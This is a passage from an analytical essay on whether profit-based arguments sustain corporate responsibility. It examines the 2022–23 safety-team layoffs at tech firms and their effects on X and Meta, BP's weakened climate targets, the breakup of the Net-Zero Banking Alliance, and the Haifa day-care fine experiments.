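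Companies mostly replied that the work continued elsewhere. Montgomery said in October that Microsoft was putting more of it "within the individual product teams", and the company later told Duffy that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI, including new teams. It also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. Former members of Ethics and Society said product staff often couldn't see how those rules applied to them, and that explaining this had been the team's job. Moving specialists into product groups might solve that problem, but they then report to the managers whose launches they may need to delay.

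Twitch had increased its use of outside contractors to handle user reports, which one former employee thought made managers comfortable cutting the safety team. The employee said the contractors could apply existing rules but were less useful for working out what the rules should be. Twitter similarly kept most of its contract moderators and lost most of its safety engineers and policy staff. Companies under pressure seem to have protected the daily handling of complaints better than the work of anticipating new problems, whose benefits arrive later and are harder to count.

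Some critics thought Musk had made the other cuts easier. "Twitter making the first move provided cover for them," Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project told Duffy. This may explain why cuts in 2023 met less resistance, but Musk can't have started the trend, because Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, before he owned Twitter. Microsoft made its first reduction in October.

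### Advertisers and X

The business case for moderation at Twitter arguably became stronger after the takeover. The company needed cash, advertisers supplied nearly all of it, and many were leaving because they worried about what would appear beside their ads. Michigan Public's *Twitter layoffs begin, sparking a lawsuit and backlash* (2022) reported that campaigners called for a boycott within days of the first layoffs. Roth published his 15% figure partly to reassure advertisers.

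Musk said in April 2023 that most advertisers had returned and the company was roughly breaking even. That November, Apple, Disney, IBM and other advertisers suspended their spending on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the watchdog group Media Matters found large brands' ads next to pro-Nazi content. X responded by suing Media Matters.

In August 2024 X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies. It alleged that the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which set common standards on where brands should advertise, had organised an illegal boycott. The federation closed the alliance within days, saying it could not afford to continue. In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission allowed two big advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that they did not steer clients away from platforms over political content.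 Advertisers that joined a boycott now had to consider the risk of lawsuits and regulatory action, so X had less reason to fear another boycott.

Even so, advertising revenue did not return to its earlier level. Twitter had $4.5 billion of advertising revenue in the year before the purchase, according to *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was a Fantasy*. X, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025. SpaceX's filing reported a rise of $116 million on the year before, but the total was still 60% below Twitter's. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that X and Musk's AI company xAI together brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone had once earned in a quarter.

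X's cuts to its safety staff may have cost it more than they saved. X told the Australian regulator that it had 1,213 fewer trust-and-safety staff by May 2023. If each had cost $200,000 a year, which is probably too high since many were contractors, the cuts would have saved about $240 million a year. X's annual advertising revenue fell by $2.7 billion, so on these assumptions the cuts lost money if they caused even a tenth of that fall.

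The cuts may well have caused that much of the advertising loss, but nobody has isolated their share. Advertisers were also reacting to Musk's own posts, his decision to readmit banned accounts and the confusion at the company. They might have left even if he had kept the full safety team.

### Effects on harmful content

Researchers have mostly tried to measure the effects of the cuts by comparing Twitter before and after the takeover. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, used automated analysis to find English-language antisemitic tweets posted between June 2022 and February 2023. The weekly average rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 afterwards, a 106% increase, according to the eSafety Commissioner's summary.

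A University of Southern California team followed samples of users who posted hate speech and found that these users' average daily output of it nearly doubled. This is better evidence about people who were already hateful than about what an ordinary user saw.

Neither design can separate the effect of the layoffs from that of other events that autumn. The rapper Kanye West's antisemitic posts caused a public row in October 2022, just before the takeover. In November Twitter announced an amnesty for banned accounts. X told the Australian regulator that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia, including 194 that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. It said it had not monitored the reinstated accounts more closely than others. Readmitting them was a policy decision that Musk could have made without the layoffs.

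Some increases in hate speech also began before the layoffs, which counts against the layoffs as their cause. The Network Contagion Research Institute told KQED that use of one racial slur rose by 500% "as soon as Elon Musk walked in the door", about a week before the first layoffs. Trolls were apparently testing the new owner. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey and colleagues (2025) tracked several kinds of hate speech, including racism and transphobia, until June 2023. They found a weekly rate about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase. The rise began just before the purchase and lasted until at least May. The researchers said they could not attribute it to any particular policy at X.

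X argued that the number of hateful posts was the wrong measure because the company was reducing how many people saw them. It said it had labelled more than 700,000 posts as hateful and that these got 81% less reach. Both sides could be right, since the number of hateful posts can rise while each one reaches fewer people. However, X's reach figure covers only the posts it found, and outsiders have had little access to the data needed to check it.

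The regulator's figures on response times reflect staffing more directly. After the acquisition, Twitter's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages.

Australian users made about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, so daily reports rose by roughly a fifth. Twitter upheld fewer than 1% of them in both periods, so its standards for ordinary reports don't seem to have changed much. More reports and fewer staff would both slow the responses, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

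Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reports that X later stopped working with the outside vendor it had used to detect child sexual abuse material, and that NBC then found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material. X said it would replace the vendor with its own technology. There is no comparable count from before the change, so NBC's finding shows a severe problem but not how much of it the change caused.

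### Money and politics at Meta

The changes Meta made in January 2025 are hard to explain by a shortage of money. Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that the company would end its US fact-checking programme, which paid outside organisations to assess posts, and let users write corrective notes instead, as X did. Meta would also lift some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender. It would use automated systems mainly to detect illegal and severe violations, and would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them.

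In 2022, Meta said it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016, which is less than 0.1% of its 2024 revenue. Kaplan cited free speech and moderation errors as his reasons, estimating that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg called the recent election, which Donald Trump had won, a "cultural tipping point". Platformer attributed the retreat partly to Musk's example, which it thought Zuckerberg had followed more cautiously. It also attributed it partly to hearings in which the Republican congressman Jim Jordan attacked platforms for discussing content removals with the Biden administration.

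Political and financial explanations overlap, because a government can make moderation expensive. Meta was about to defend itself against a federal antitrust suit, and Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. The previous administration had criticised companies for moderating too little. A company that expects the new one to punish moderation has a financial reason to change its rules, even if its moderators cost almost nothing. Zuckerberg may also have believed what he said. Since the political incentive and his stated beliefs both favoured the January 2025 decision, the decision itself is poor evidence that either one motivated it.

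The motives for the 2022–23 layoffs are easier to identify. Meta's general cuts followed falling revenue and pressure from shareholders, and Microsoft's followed a commercial race. Twitter's general layoffs were consistent with the financial reasons Musk gave, but the amnesty for banned accounts had no obvious savings and frightened the advertisers he needed. His views on free speech better explain that decision. A profit-seeking owner with the same debts might have laid off as many people but kept the bans.

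Meta's data suggest that harmful content rose slightly after January 2025. In its integrity report for the first quarter, Meta put bullying and harassment at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07% in the previous quarter, and violent and graphic content at about 0.09%, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta also said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. It estimates how common violations are by checking a sample of what users see against its rules. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count, so the estimates can't detect harm from loosening the rules.

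Advertisers did not leave Meta as they had left X, and Meta's revenue continued to grow through 2025. Most brands could do without X, but small businesses that depend on Facebook and Instagram for customers can't easily go elsewhere. The threat of losing advertisers, which had helped to create safety teams at both companies, was apparently much weaker for Meta.

### Meta's 2026 settlement

In August 2026 Meta agreed to one of the largest settlements any technology company has made, which might look like a delayed consequence of its safety cuts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit that mainly alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that drove children to use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13.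 Meta denied the allegations in the settlement filing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge approved the deal with 29 states the day it was announced.

News reports gave slightly different totals for Meta's settlement. Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026) used the maximum in the court papers, while Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) included other lawsuits. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections for young people, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026).

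The attorney general's account does not mention the layoffs of 2022–23, the moderation changes of 2025 or the loss of any safety team. Many of the features the settlement restricts, such as visible like counts and frequent notifications, are much older than the cuts. The settlement is therefore not evidence that Meta's savings on safety staff led to later losses. It does suggest that a product can earn money for years before its maker pays for alleged harm to users. That delay makes safety work look unprofitable in an annual budget.

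The payment may also have come too late and been too small to change that calculation. The full $17.1 billion over ten years is about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Rossini (2026) makes the same comparison in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. If Meta pays the guaranteed $12.1 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, they are worth about $7.4 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Meta's shares fell only 0.4% in early trading on the day of the news.

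The settlement's other terms may cost Meta more than the payment. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will check compliance. An injunction forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which makes it riskier for the company to advertise a safety pledge without a programme behind it.

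If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour, the night-time block expands to run from 10pm to 7am, and Meta owes the extra $5 billion. Rossini saw this as a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube. The states may have asked for the arrangement, but it makes commercial sense for Meta if the company's main fear is that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram will open another app.

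## Retracted and weakened climate pledges

Technology companies seldom promised to employ a particular number of safety staff, so it is hard to say whether their layoffs broke a promise. Climate pledges are easier to check because most have a figure and a deadline. Many are net-zero targets, promises to cut a company's greenhouse gas emissions by a given date and balance the rest with removals such as tree planting. Several oil companies and banks have weakened or dropped climate pledges since 2022, and BP did so twice in two years.

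### BP's three plans for 2030

In August 2020 BP announced that it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to about 1.5 million. According to BP's *Form 6-K* (2020), the company would also raise its low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year, and develop 50 gigawatts of renewable capacity, up from 2.5.

BP gave moral as well as financial reasons for its pledge to produce less oil. Its chief executive, Bernard Looney, called the coming decade "critical for the world in the fight against climate change", and its chairman, Helge Lund, said the plan was right for shareholders and "wider society". But most of the announcement was a business case. BP thought energy markets were shifting towards low-carbon power, and it forecast a return on capital of 12–14% in 2025 with oil at $50–60 a barrel. Oil averaged about $42 a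 barrel in 2020, so promising to produce less did not look expensive.

BP's planned production cut looked much more expensive in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped push the average oil price to about $101 a barrel. BP earned a 30.5% return on capital that year, and in February 2023 it reduced the planned cut from 40% to 25%. BP (2023) gave energy security and affordability as its reasons. These had some basis, since Fortune (2023) noted that oil companies, after years of criticism over climate change, now faced calls from governments to produce more.

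BP's forecasts suggest a further reason. It planned to spend up to $8 billion more by 2030 on oil and gas, and the same amount on what it called transition growth engines, which included the shops at its filling stations. It expected the extra oil and gas spending to add $3–4 billion to its yearly earnings by 2030, but the transition spending to add only $2 billion. Among the transition businesses, it expected returns above 15% from bioenergy and from shops and vehicle charging, but only 6–8% from renewable power.

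A climate programme can make money, perform exactly as managers expected, and still lose its business case because something else has become more profitable. If BP put $5 billion into renewables at a 7% return when it could have earned 15% on oil, it would give up roughly $400 million a year.

In February 2025 BP dropped its goal of cutting production and planned to increase output above its current level. In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year, with expected returns above 15%. It cut spending on the transition businesses to $1.5–2 billion a year, over $5 billion less than it had planned. In a footnote, BP "retired" all the aims it had first announced on 4 August 2020.

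| Plan | Oil and gas output in 2030 (million barrels a day) | Change from 2019 | Oil price BP assumed | Main reason BP gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 | −40% | $50–60 | Markets moving to low-carbon energy |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 | −25% | $70 | Energy security and affordability |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 | −4% to −12% | $70 | Cash flow and returns |

Higher oil prices can explain BP's retreat in 2023 better than its retreat in 2025. BP assumed $70 a barrel both times, which after inflation was slightly less in 2025. But by then its shareholders had lost patience. BP's share price had risen 1.2% in five years, compared with 37% for Shell and 41% for Chevron, according to City AM's *Elliott takes up £3.8bn stake in BP*. Elliott, an investment firm known for pressing companies to change course, had bought about 5% of BP and wanted it to spend less on renewables.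 BNN Bloomberg's *BP investors welcome Elliott as oil major readies strategy reset* (2025) quoted other shareholders who thought BP had invested in clean power at the wrong time.

Elliott probably made the reversal faster or larger, but did not start it. BP had weakened the target two years earlier, and Lund said the board had spent 12 months on the new strategy. McFarlane and Nasralla (2025) reported in *Activist Elliott meets BP investors to discuss more changes, sources say* that after the reversal, Elliott still wanted BP to eventually leave renewable power generation completely.

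Murray Auchincloss, Looney's successor, called the company's earlier optimism about the speed of the transition "misplaced" and said it had gone "too far, too fast" (Webb and Anchondo, 2025, *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*). He also told shareholders at BP's *2025 annual general meeting* (2025) that "the world changed". The first explanation implies that the business case was unsound from the beginning, while the second implies that it may have been sound in 2020 and reversed later. Auchincloss did not say whether the moral reasons of 2020 still applied.

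The reversal may have done less harm to the climate than the production figures suggest. BP had planned to make the 40% cut through "active portfolio management", which largely means selling oil and gas fields, and the buyers would probably have kept pumping. Part of the 2023 change was a decision to keep some of these fields longer. The target also left out BP's share of production at Rosneft, the Russian oil company. When BP stopped counting its Russian production in 2022, its reported total fell to about 40% below the 2019 level, but the Russian wells did not close. The cut in low-carbon investment may matter more, unless other companies build the wind and solar farms that BP would have built.

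BP kept much closer to its target for emissions from its own operations, such as the fuel it burns on its platforms. By February 2025 it had cut them by about 38% since 2019, well beyond its 2025 target of 20%. It then weakened its 2030 target, which Argus Media noted had been a 50% cut, to 45–50%. The new target is still stricter than the 30–35% BP promised in 2020. But operational emissions are a small part of an oil company's effect on the climate, because most of the carbon is released when customers burn the fuel.

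Since then BP's finances have improved. Conflict in the Middle East pushed up oil prices in 2026, and BP expected its net debt to fall from $22.3 billion to around $14 billion in a single quarter, according to Dow Jones' *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). Although BP could now afford to restore some of its low-carbon spending, Dow Jones expected it to put more capital into oil and gas, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the only reason for the cuts. BP also announced a charge of $3–4.5 billion against its transition businesses and said its new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, would present a strategy in December.

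Shell made a smaller retreat from its climate pledges in 2024. It had promised to cut its carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy it sells, by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. It lowered the 2030 target to 15–20% and dropped the 2035 target, citing uncertainty about the speed of the transition. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) found the revisions in small print on page 49 of a Shell report. Even the original targets allowed total emissions to rise if Shell sold more energy, so Shell had promised less than BP had.

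### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks made their best-known climate pledge through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which a United Nations finance body launched with 43 banks in April 2021. Membership later passed 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed through loans and investments into line with net zero by 2050. They also agreed to set targets for 2030, starting with the most polluting industries, and to report progress every year.

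If only one bank refuses to lend to a coal company, a rival can make the loan and take the fees, and the coal company still gets its money. A joint pledge appeals to banks because each loses less business by refusing when most large banks follow similar rules. Membership also gave banks a recognised standard to show to investors and regulators.

But acting jointly exposed the banks to a legal risk that separate targets would have avoided. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Republican politicians in the United States argued that the alliance was a cartel meant to cut off finance to oil and coal. In 2022 a group of Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks. Texas reviewed whether members were boycotting energy companies, which could have cost them the state's bond business. In November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the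 presidential election, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production, which the managers denied. The case concerned the managers' shareholdings in coal companies, but banks could see how states might apply the same argument to lending.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, and Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by 7 January 2025. The banks generally said they would continue working on climate goals independently, and they did not blame political pressure, but the timing suggests it was the main reason. The profits from lending to oil companies or wind farms cannot have changed much in about a month, whereas the legal and political risk of staying had just risen sharply.

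Another reason the departures were so fast is that each one can raise the cost of membership for the banks that remain. Suppose membership is worth $7 million a year to each of five banks and $5 million to a sixth. Hostile investigations cost the six banks $36 million a year in total, or $6 million each, so only the sixth bank gains by leaving. If it leaves and the investigations still cost $36 million in total, each of the remaining five pays $7.2 million for a membership worth $7 million, and all five would then do better to leave.

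The figures are only an illustration, and real investigators might not keep up the same effort. Departures also make membership less valuable, because a bank that stays has less protection against losing clients to rivals outside. A bank that expects others to leave has a reason to leave early, since the last members attract the most attention. In practice, the alliance's promise came close to depending on what rivals did, although it had no formal condition to that effect.

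The departures spread to countries where the American legal threat was weaker. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit et al., 2025) counted a dozen North American banks that had left, as well as HSBC and Barclays. To keep the alliance together, the remaining members voted in April 2025 to drop the requirement that targets fit a 1.5°C limit on global warming, but banks kept leaving. The alliance suspended its work in August, and in October its members voted to end it as a membership organisation, leaving its guidance available for any bank to use.

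Some banks that left the alliance also weakened their own targets, although leaving did not require them to. Tatlow found that Wells Fargo had dropped its targets for emissions across its full value chain, which includes the companies it finances, and that UBS had delayed a target from 2025 to 2035. Both banks announced the changes in neutral terms, Wells Fargo in a drop-down section of its website and UBS on page 44 of a report.

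### What became of targets due in 2020

Retreats by oil companies and large banks are a poor guide to what usually happens, because these companies attract far more attention than most firms with climate targets. Jiang and colleagues' study of 2020 emissions targets gives a better idea. Of its 1,041 firms, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 reported missing them, and 320 stopped reporting before the outcome was known.

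A disappeared target was not necessarily missed. Some of the 320 firms had replaced theirs with a more ambitious target for a later year, and on average the 320 had cut emissions about as much as the firms that succeeded. But many were behind schedule when they stopped reporting on their targets. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for absolute targets, which limit total emissions, and found that 63% of those that disappeared would have failed. If the same share applies to all 320, about 200 firms missed their targets. Adding the 88 known failures gives a failure rate of around 28%, about three times the reported rate.

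Even on that estimate, most firms kept their promises. But the promised cuts were fairly modest, averaging 24%, and the firms reported their own progress. Firms with 2020 targets also had better environmental records than others that reported to the same database. The study left out firms that stopped reporting to the database altogether, so it may understate how many targets disappeared.

The number of admitted failures can be misleading. Of the 28 energy firms in the sample, only two reported a missed target, but 11 let theirs disappear. Only 15% of disappearances across the whole sample took place in 2020, so Covid was not the main cause.

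Firms also had little reason to admit missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed theirs, and only 26 of these acknowledged it. The press covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three firms had admitted them. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did about 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time of the articles, and shareholders filed environmental proposals at both companies the following year. Two firms are too few to show that the articles caused this, but other managers could reasonably conclude that admitting a missed target would hurt their firm more than staying silent.

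Across the whole sample, missing a target had no more effect on media sentiment or environmental ratings than on share prices, although announcing one had improved both sentiment and ratings. A firm could therefore gain most of the reputational benefit at the start and lose little of it by failing. Most of these firms had almost nothing to lose by abandoning a target, so even a small yearly shortfall would have been enough to make a profit-seeking manager give up.

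Targets disappeared at 34% of firms in countries that required environmental disclosure, compared with 22% of firms elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer to let a target disappear where scrutiny makes a public failure damaging. It's also possible that firms elsewhere were less careful about what they reported as a success.

### How many companies have retreated since

More recent counts show that the number of climate pledges is still rising. Straub and colleagues examined 1,987 of the world's largest listed companies in 2025 and found that 1,245 (63%) had a net-zero target, about 100 more than a year earlier and three times as many as in December 2020. They concluded that "rollbacks remain the exception". They also cited a review by the accounting firm PwC in which nearly 85% of companies had kept or strengthened their targets, though about one in seven had not.

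In the newest count, from July 2026, Jones found that only 34% of firms in the Russell 3000, an index that includes many smaller US companies, had disclosed a climate target in 2025, against 84% in the S&P 500. Smaller companies tend to attract less attention from campaigners and large investors, so the difference fits Vogel's view that the business case for responsibility mostly applies to famous firms.

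A net increase in these totals doesn't show how many companies dropped a target while others adopted one, and some of the rise since 2024 comes from better searches of non-English documents. More importantly, Straub and colleagues assessed what companies promised and whether they had plans, not whether their emissions fell. Of the 1,245 companies, 860 had published a plan and only 90 met all of the researchers' criteria for a credible target.

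John Lang leads Net Zero Tracker, the group behind the stocktake. He went further in its *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025), saying backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers". The group's own evidence does not support this. Tatlow, who manages its data, lists Tractor Supply, an American farm-goods retailer that dropped all its climate targets, and Volvo, which changed its 2030 target from a 75% cut in emissions to 65–75%.

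The food industry is another exception. Straub and colleagues compared the targets of the 30 largest food and agriculture companies in January and July 2025 and found that the total had barely changed, from 104 to 106. But the companies had removed 20 targets due before 2035 and added six, while they had removed five due between 2040 and 2050 and added 23. The researchers thought some of the abandoned targets had never been credible, so the change might make companies' promises more honest. The later deadlines also mean that fewer managers will have to account for the results while still in their jobs.

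### Targets that change but keep their name

Retreats are easiest to miss when a company keeps a net-zero target but changes what it covers or when it is due. HSBC had promised to reach net zero by 2030 in its own operations, business travel and supply chain. Tatlow found that the bank had replaced this with a 40% cut by 2030 and moved net zero to 2050, announcing the change on a web page that said it had "revisited" the goal.

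Delaying a zero-emissions target from 2030 to 2050 can greatly increase a company's total emissions, even if the pledge keeps the same name. A company that emitted 100 units in 2020 would emit another 500 if its emissions fell in a straight line to zero in 2030. It would emit another 1,400 if they fell by 40% by 2030 and then steadily to zero in 2050. Because warming depends mainly on total emissions, the later target allows nearly three times as much warming.

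Changing the baseline year can also weaken a target. If a company emitted 100 units in 2015 and 120 in 2019, a 30% cut from 2015 levels requires it to reach 70 units, but the same percentage cut from 2019 levels requires only 84. Narrowing the target's scope can weaken it even more. If 90% of a company's emissions come from its suppliers and customers, a target that no longer includes them covers only a tenth of the emissions it did before.

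BP's case would be just as hard to see in a simple count of pledges. In 2025 it kept its ambition to reach net zero by 2050 but abandoned much of the programme behind it, including the production cut and most of the low-carbon spending.

Tatlow recommends that companies put any changes to their targets on the first page of their sustainability reports and publicise them as widely as the original targets. Few companies have much reason to do this voluntarily. Shell printed its old targets beside the new ones, which let readers compare them, but it did so on page 49.

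### Why some companies retreated and others continued

Lost profitability best explains why BP weakened its climate pledge. It first did so after oil became more profitable, and kept weakening the pledge when renewables earned less than the alternatives. The timing also supports this explanation, because the first retreat came almost two years before Trump's re-election and before Elliott's stake became public.

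Executives often prefer to say that the target was never realistic. This explanation has some merit, particularly in industries that lack a cheap substitute for fossil fuel. FedEx, for example, cited the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel. But Jiang and colleagues found that firms with more ambitious targets were no more likely to report missing them, so excessive ambition doesn't seem to be the usual cause of failure. A company can often meet a difficult target if it spends enough, so managers who call a target unrealistic may mean that they aren't willing to pay for it.

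Political and legal risk explains the American banks' retreat better than profitability does. It also seems to explain why Tractor Supply withdrew its targets in June 2024, after a conservative campaign against its diversity and climate policies. Yet the number of large US companies with net-zero targets rose from 279 to 304 in the year to September 2025, even as the federal government abandoned its own. Political pressure apparently did the most damage where companies had acted jointly or where campaigners had singled out a particular company. Companies that had set their own targets and attracted no hostile attention could usually keep them.

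Some companies may have kept cutting emissions but stopped talking about it. This practice, known as greenhushing, is hard to measure because it leaves little evidence. Straub and colleagues mention earlier research by the NewClimate Institute, one of the groups behind the stocktake, which found no sign that it was widespread. But silence was common long before climate policy became so contentious in the United States. Of the 633 firms that met their 2020 targets, only 12 issued a press release about it. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has given up, although the disappearance of a target from its reports is stronger evidence.

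Many companies seem to have kept their targets because pursuing them was still profitable. Net Zero Tracker attributes the continued growth in pledges partly to companies wanting to protect their investments. Thomas Hale, an Oxford professor who works on the stocktake, said US companies needed to keep pace with the EU and China, where climate policy increasingly affects who can compete. Goodyear, eBay and the drug company Merck all adopted net-zero targets in the year to September 2025. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, and nobody has surveyed the companies' motives. They are consistent with an International Energy Agency forecast, cited by Straub and colleagues, that the world would invest twice as much in clean energy as in fossil fuels in 2025.

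This suggests that the business case for renewable power had not collapsed in general. A return of 6–8% is poor for a company that can earn 15% on oil, but it may be acceptable to an electricity company without oil projects to invest in. BP's experience is therefore a weak guide to what a utility will do.

BP also kept the low-carbon businesses that it thought would pay best. In 2023 it had expected returns above 15% from bioenergy and from shops and vehicle charging. In 2025 it continued to invest selectively in biogas, biofuels and charging while looking for partners to share the cost of wind and solar. Despite the higher forecasts, by October 2026 O'Neill had put BP's US biogas business up for sale, and the multibillion-dollar charge covered businesses including bioenergy, vehicle charging and renewable power.

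## Does arguing from profit make a commitment weaker or stronger?

Meta and BP both argued that responsible conduct would be profitable, and both retreated when it seemed less so. It is unclear whether arguing from profit contributed to these retreats, because nobody knows what either company would have done if its executives had talked only about duty. Comparing them with companies whose executives did talk only about duty doesn't help much, because companies don't choose their arguments at random.

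### Why the retreats can't settle it

Even if profit arguments didn't weaken commitments, most failed commitments would have been justified by profit, because such arguments are so common. *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, by Georgeac and Rattan, found that 78% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, justified workforce diversity on their websites as good for business, and fewer than 5% as a matter of fairness. If both groups dropped their programmes at the same rate, the dropped programmes justified as good for business would outnumber those justified as fair by more than fifteen to one.

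Comparing rates instead of totals removes that problem, but a worse one remains because boards differ in how much they care about safety. A board that cares little will probably argue from profit, since it has no other reason to act, and it will also be quicker to close the programme in a bad year. Programmes with a business case would then fail more often even if the argument itself had no effect.

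The same selection problem can hide a benefit of arguing from profit. Suppose managers at 100 firms make a moral argument for a safety programme, and 20 boards agree. At 100 similar firms, managers argue from profit, and 60 boards agree: 20 that a moral argument would also have won, and 40 that only want the money. When the programme stops being profitable, 15 of the 20 morally persuadable boards in each group keep it, as do 10 of the 40 others. The profit argument therefore leaves more firms with the programme (25 against 15), even though a smaller share of the boards that adopted it keep it (42% against 75%).

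The profit argument weakened nobody's commitment, and it left 25 programmes running instead of 15. But only 42% of the programmes with a business case survived, compared with 75% of those with a moral justification, so a researcher who saw only these rates would wrongly conclude that the argument had weakened commitment.

Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign the argument people hear or the incentive they face. The best-known experiments have little to do with companies.

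### Fines for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. The contract did not mention any penalty. After the researchers had counted late arrivals for four weeks, six randomly chosen centres started charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

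| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After its removal (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks and found the same pattern, except that lateness rose significantly further after the fine ended.

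This is the main reason people worry that a business case might crowd out a board's sense of duty. If directors behaved like these parents, they would not get that sense of duty back when the returns disappeared.

Gneezy and Rustichini had two explanations, though, and said they could not tell from their data which was right. The moral explanation is that parents had seen the teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her patience, but the fine turned her time into something they could buy. The fine was not expensive, since 10 shekels would also have bought at least half an hour of babysitting. They had to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed.

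The other explanation is about what parents knew, not their morals. Before the fine, they did not know what a centre would do if they were late too often. It might have refused to keep the child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse was coming, and parents still had that information after the centre cancelled it. The slow rise in lateness over the first few weeks fits this account, because parents seem to have been testing how late they could be.

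The two explanations have different implications for companies. If parents lost a sense of duty, a board that hears mostly about returns might lose one too. But if parents learned that being late had little consequence, the corporate equivalent is a firm that lets an emissions target lapse, sees that nobody minds, and drops the next one more readily. That would happen however the firm had justified the target.

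In the second study, the increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. This fits poorly with the moral explanation, because these parents presumably had the least guilt to lose. But they may also have had the most use for the extra time.

A fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which from January 2013 charged parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell 40%, from about 159 a month to 96 (Deschamps and Pénin 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The city had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the burden on staff rather than the cost, which was only about €9,000 a year. Deschamps and Pénin think this helped preserve parents' sense of obligation.

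They may be right, but the fine in Asnières differed in other ways. It rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents there had no reason to infer that a small payment was the worst that could happen, so the information explanation would also predict less lateness. There was no comparison group, and only about 0.6% of pick-ups had been late before the fine.

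Online surveys about the Haifa situation also cast some doubt on the original result. Respondents said a fine would make them late less often and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. They showed little sign of caring less about the teachers. But their answers may not match how they would behave at pickup time on a busy day.

The size of the incentive seems to matter too. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 IQ test questions and promised some of them a further 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.10 shekels did worst, even compared with those promised nothing extra. If directors respond similarly, a weak business case could do more harm than a strong one, because it changes how they think about the programme without giving them much reason to keep it.

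I would be stretching these results to apply them directly to a boardroom.

The experiments show that a financial motive can leave people behaving worse after it has gone. They don't establish whether this would happen among directors, or how large the effect would be. A business case is an argument rather than a penalty like the fine in Haifa, and a board decides as a group and keeps minutes, whereas each parent made a small private choice.

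### Messages about money and health

An experiment on home electricity use addresses the question more directly because it compared two arguments. Asensio and Delmas followed 118 households in a Los Angeles housing complex, most of them graduate students and their families. They first published results in 2015, and *The Dynamics of Behavior Change* later examined how the effects changed over time.

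The researchers metered each home for six months and then sent two groups weekly emails for 100 days. One group learned how much money it could save by using less electricity. The other learned how many pounds of air pollutants its electricity use produced and that such pollution contributes to childhood asthma and cancer. A control group received only its normal bills.

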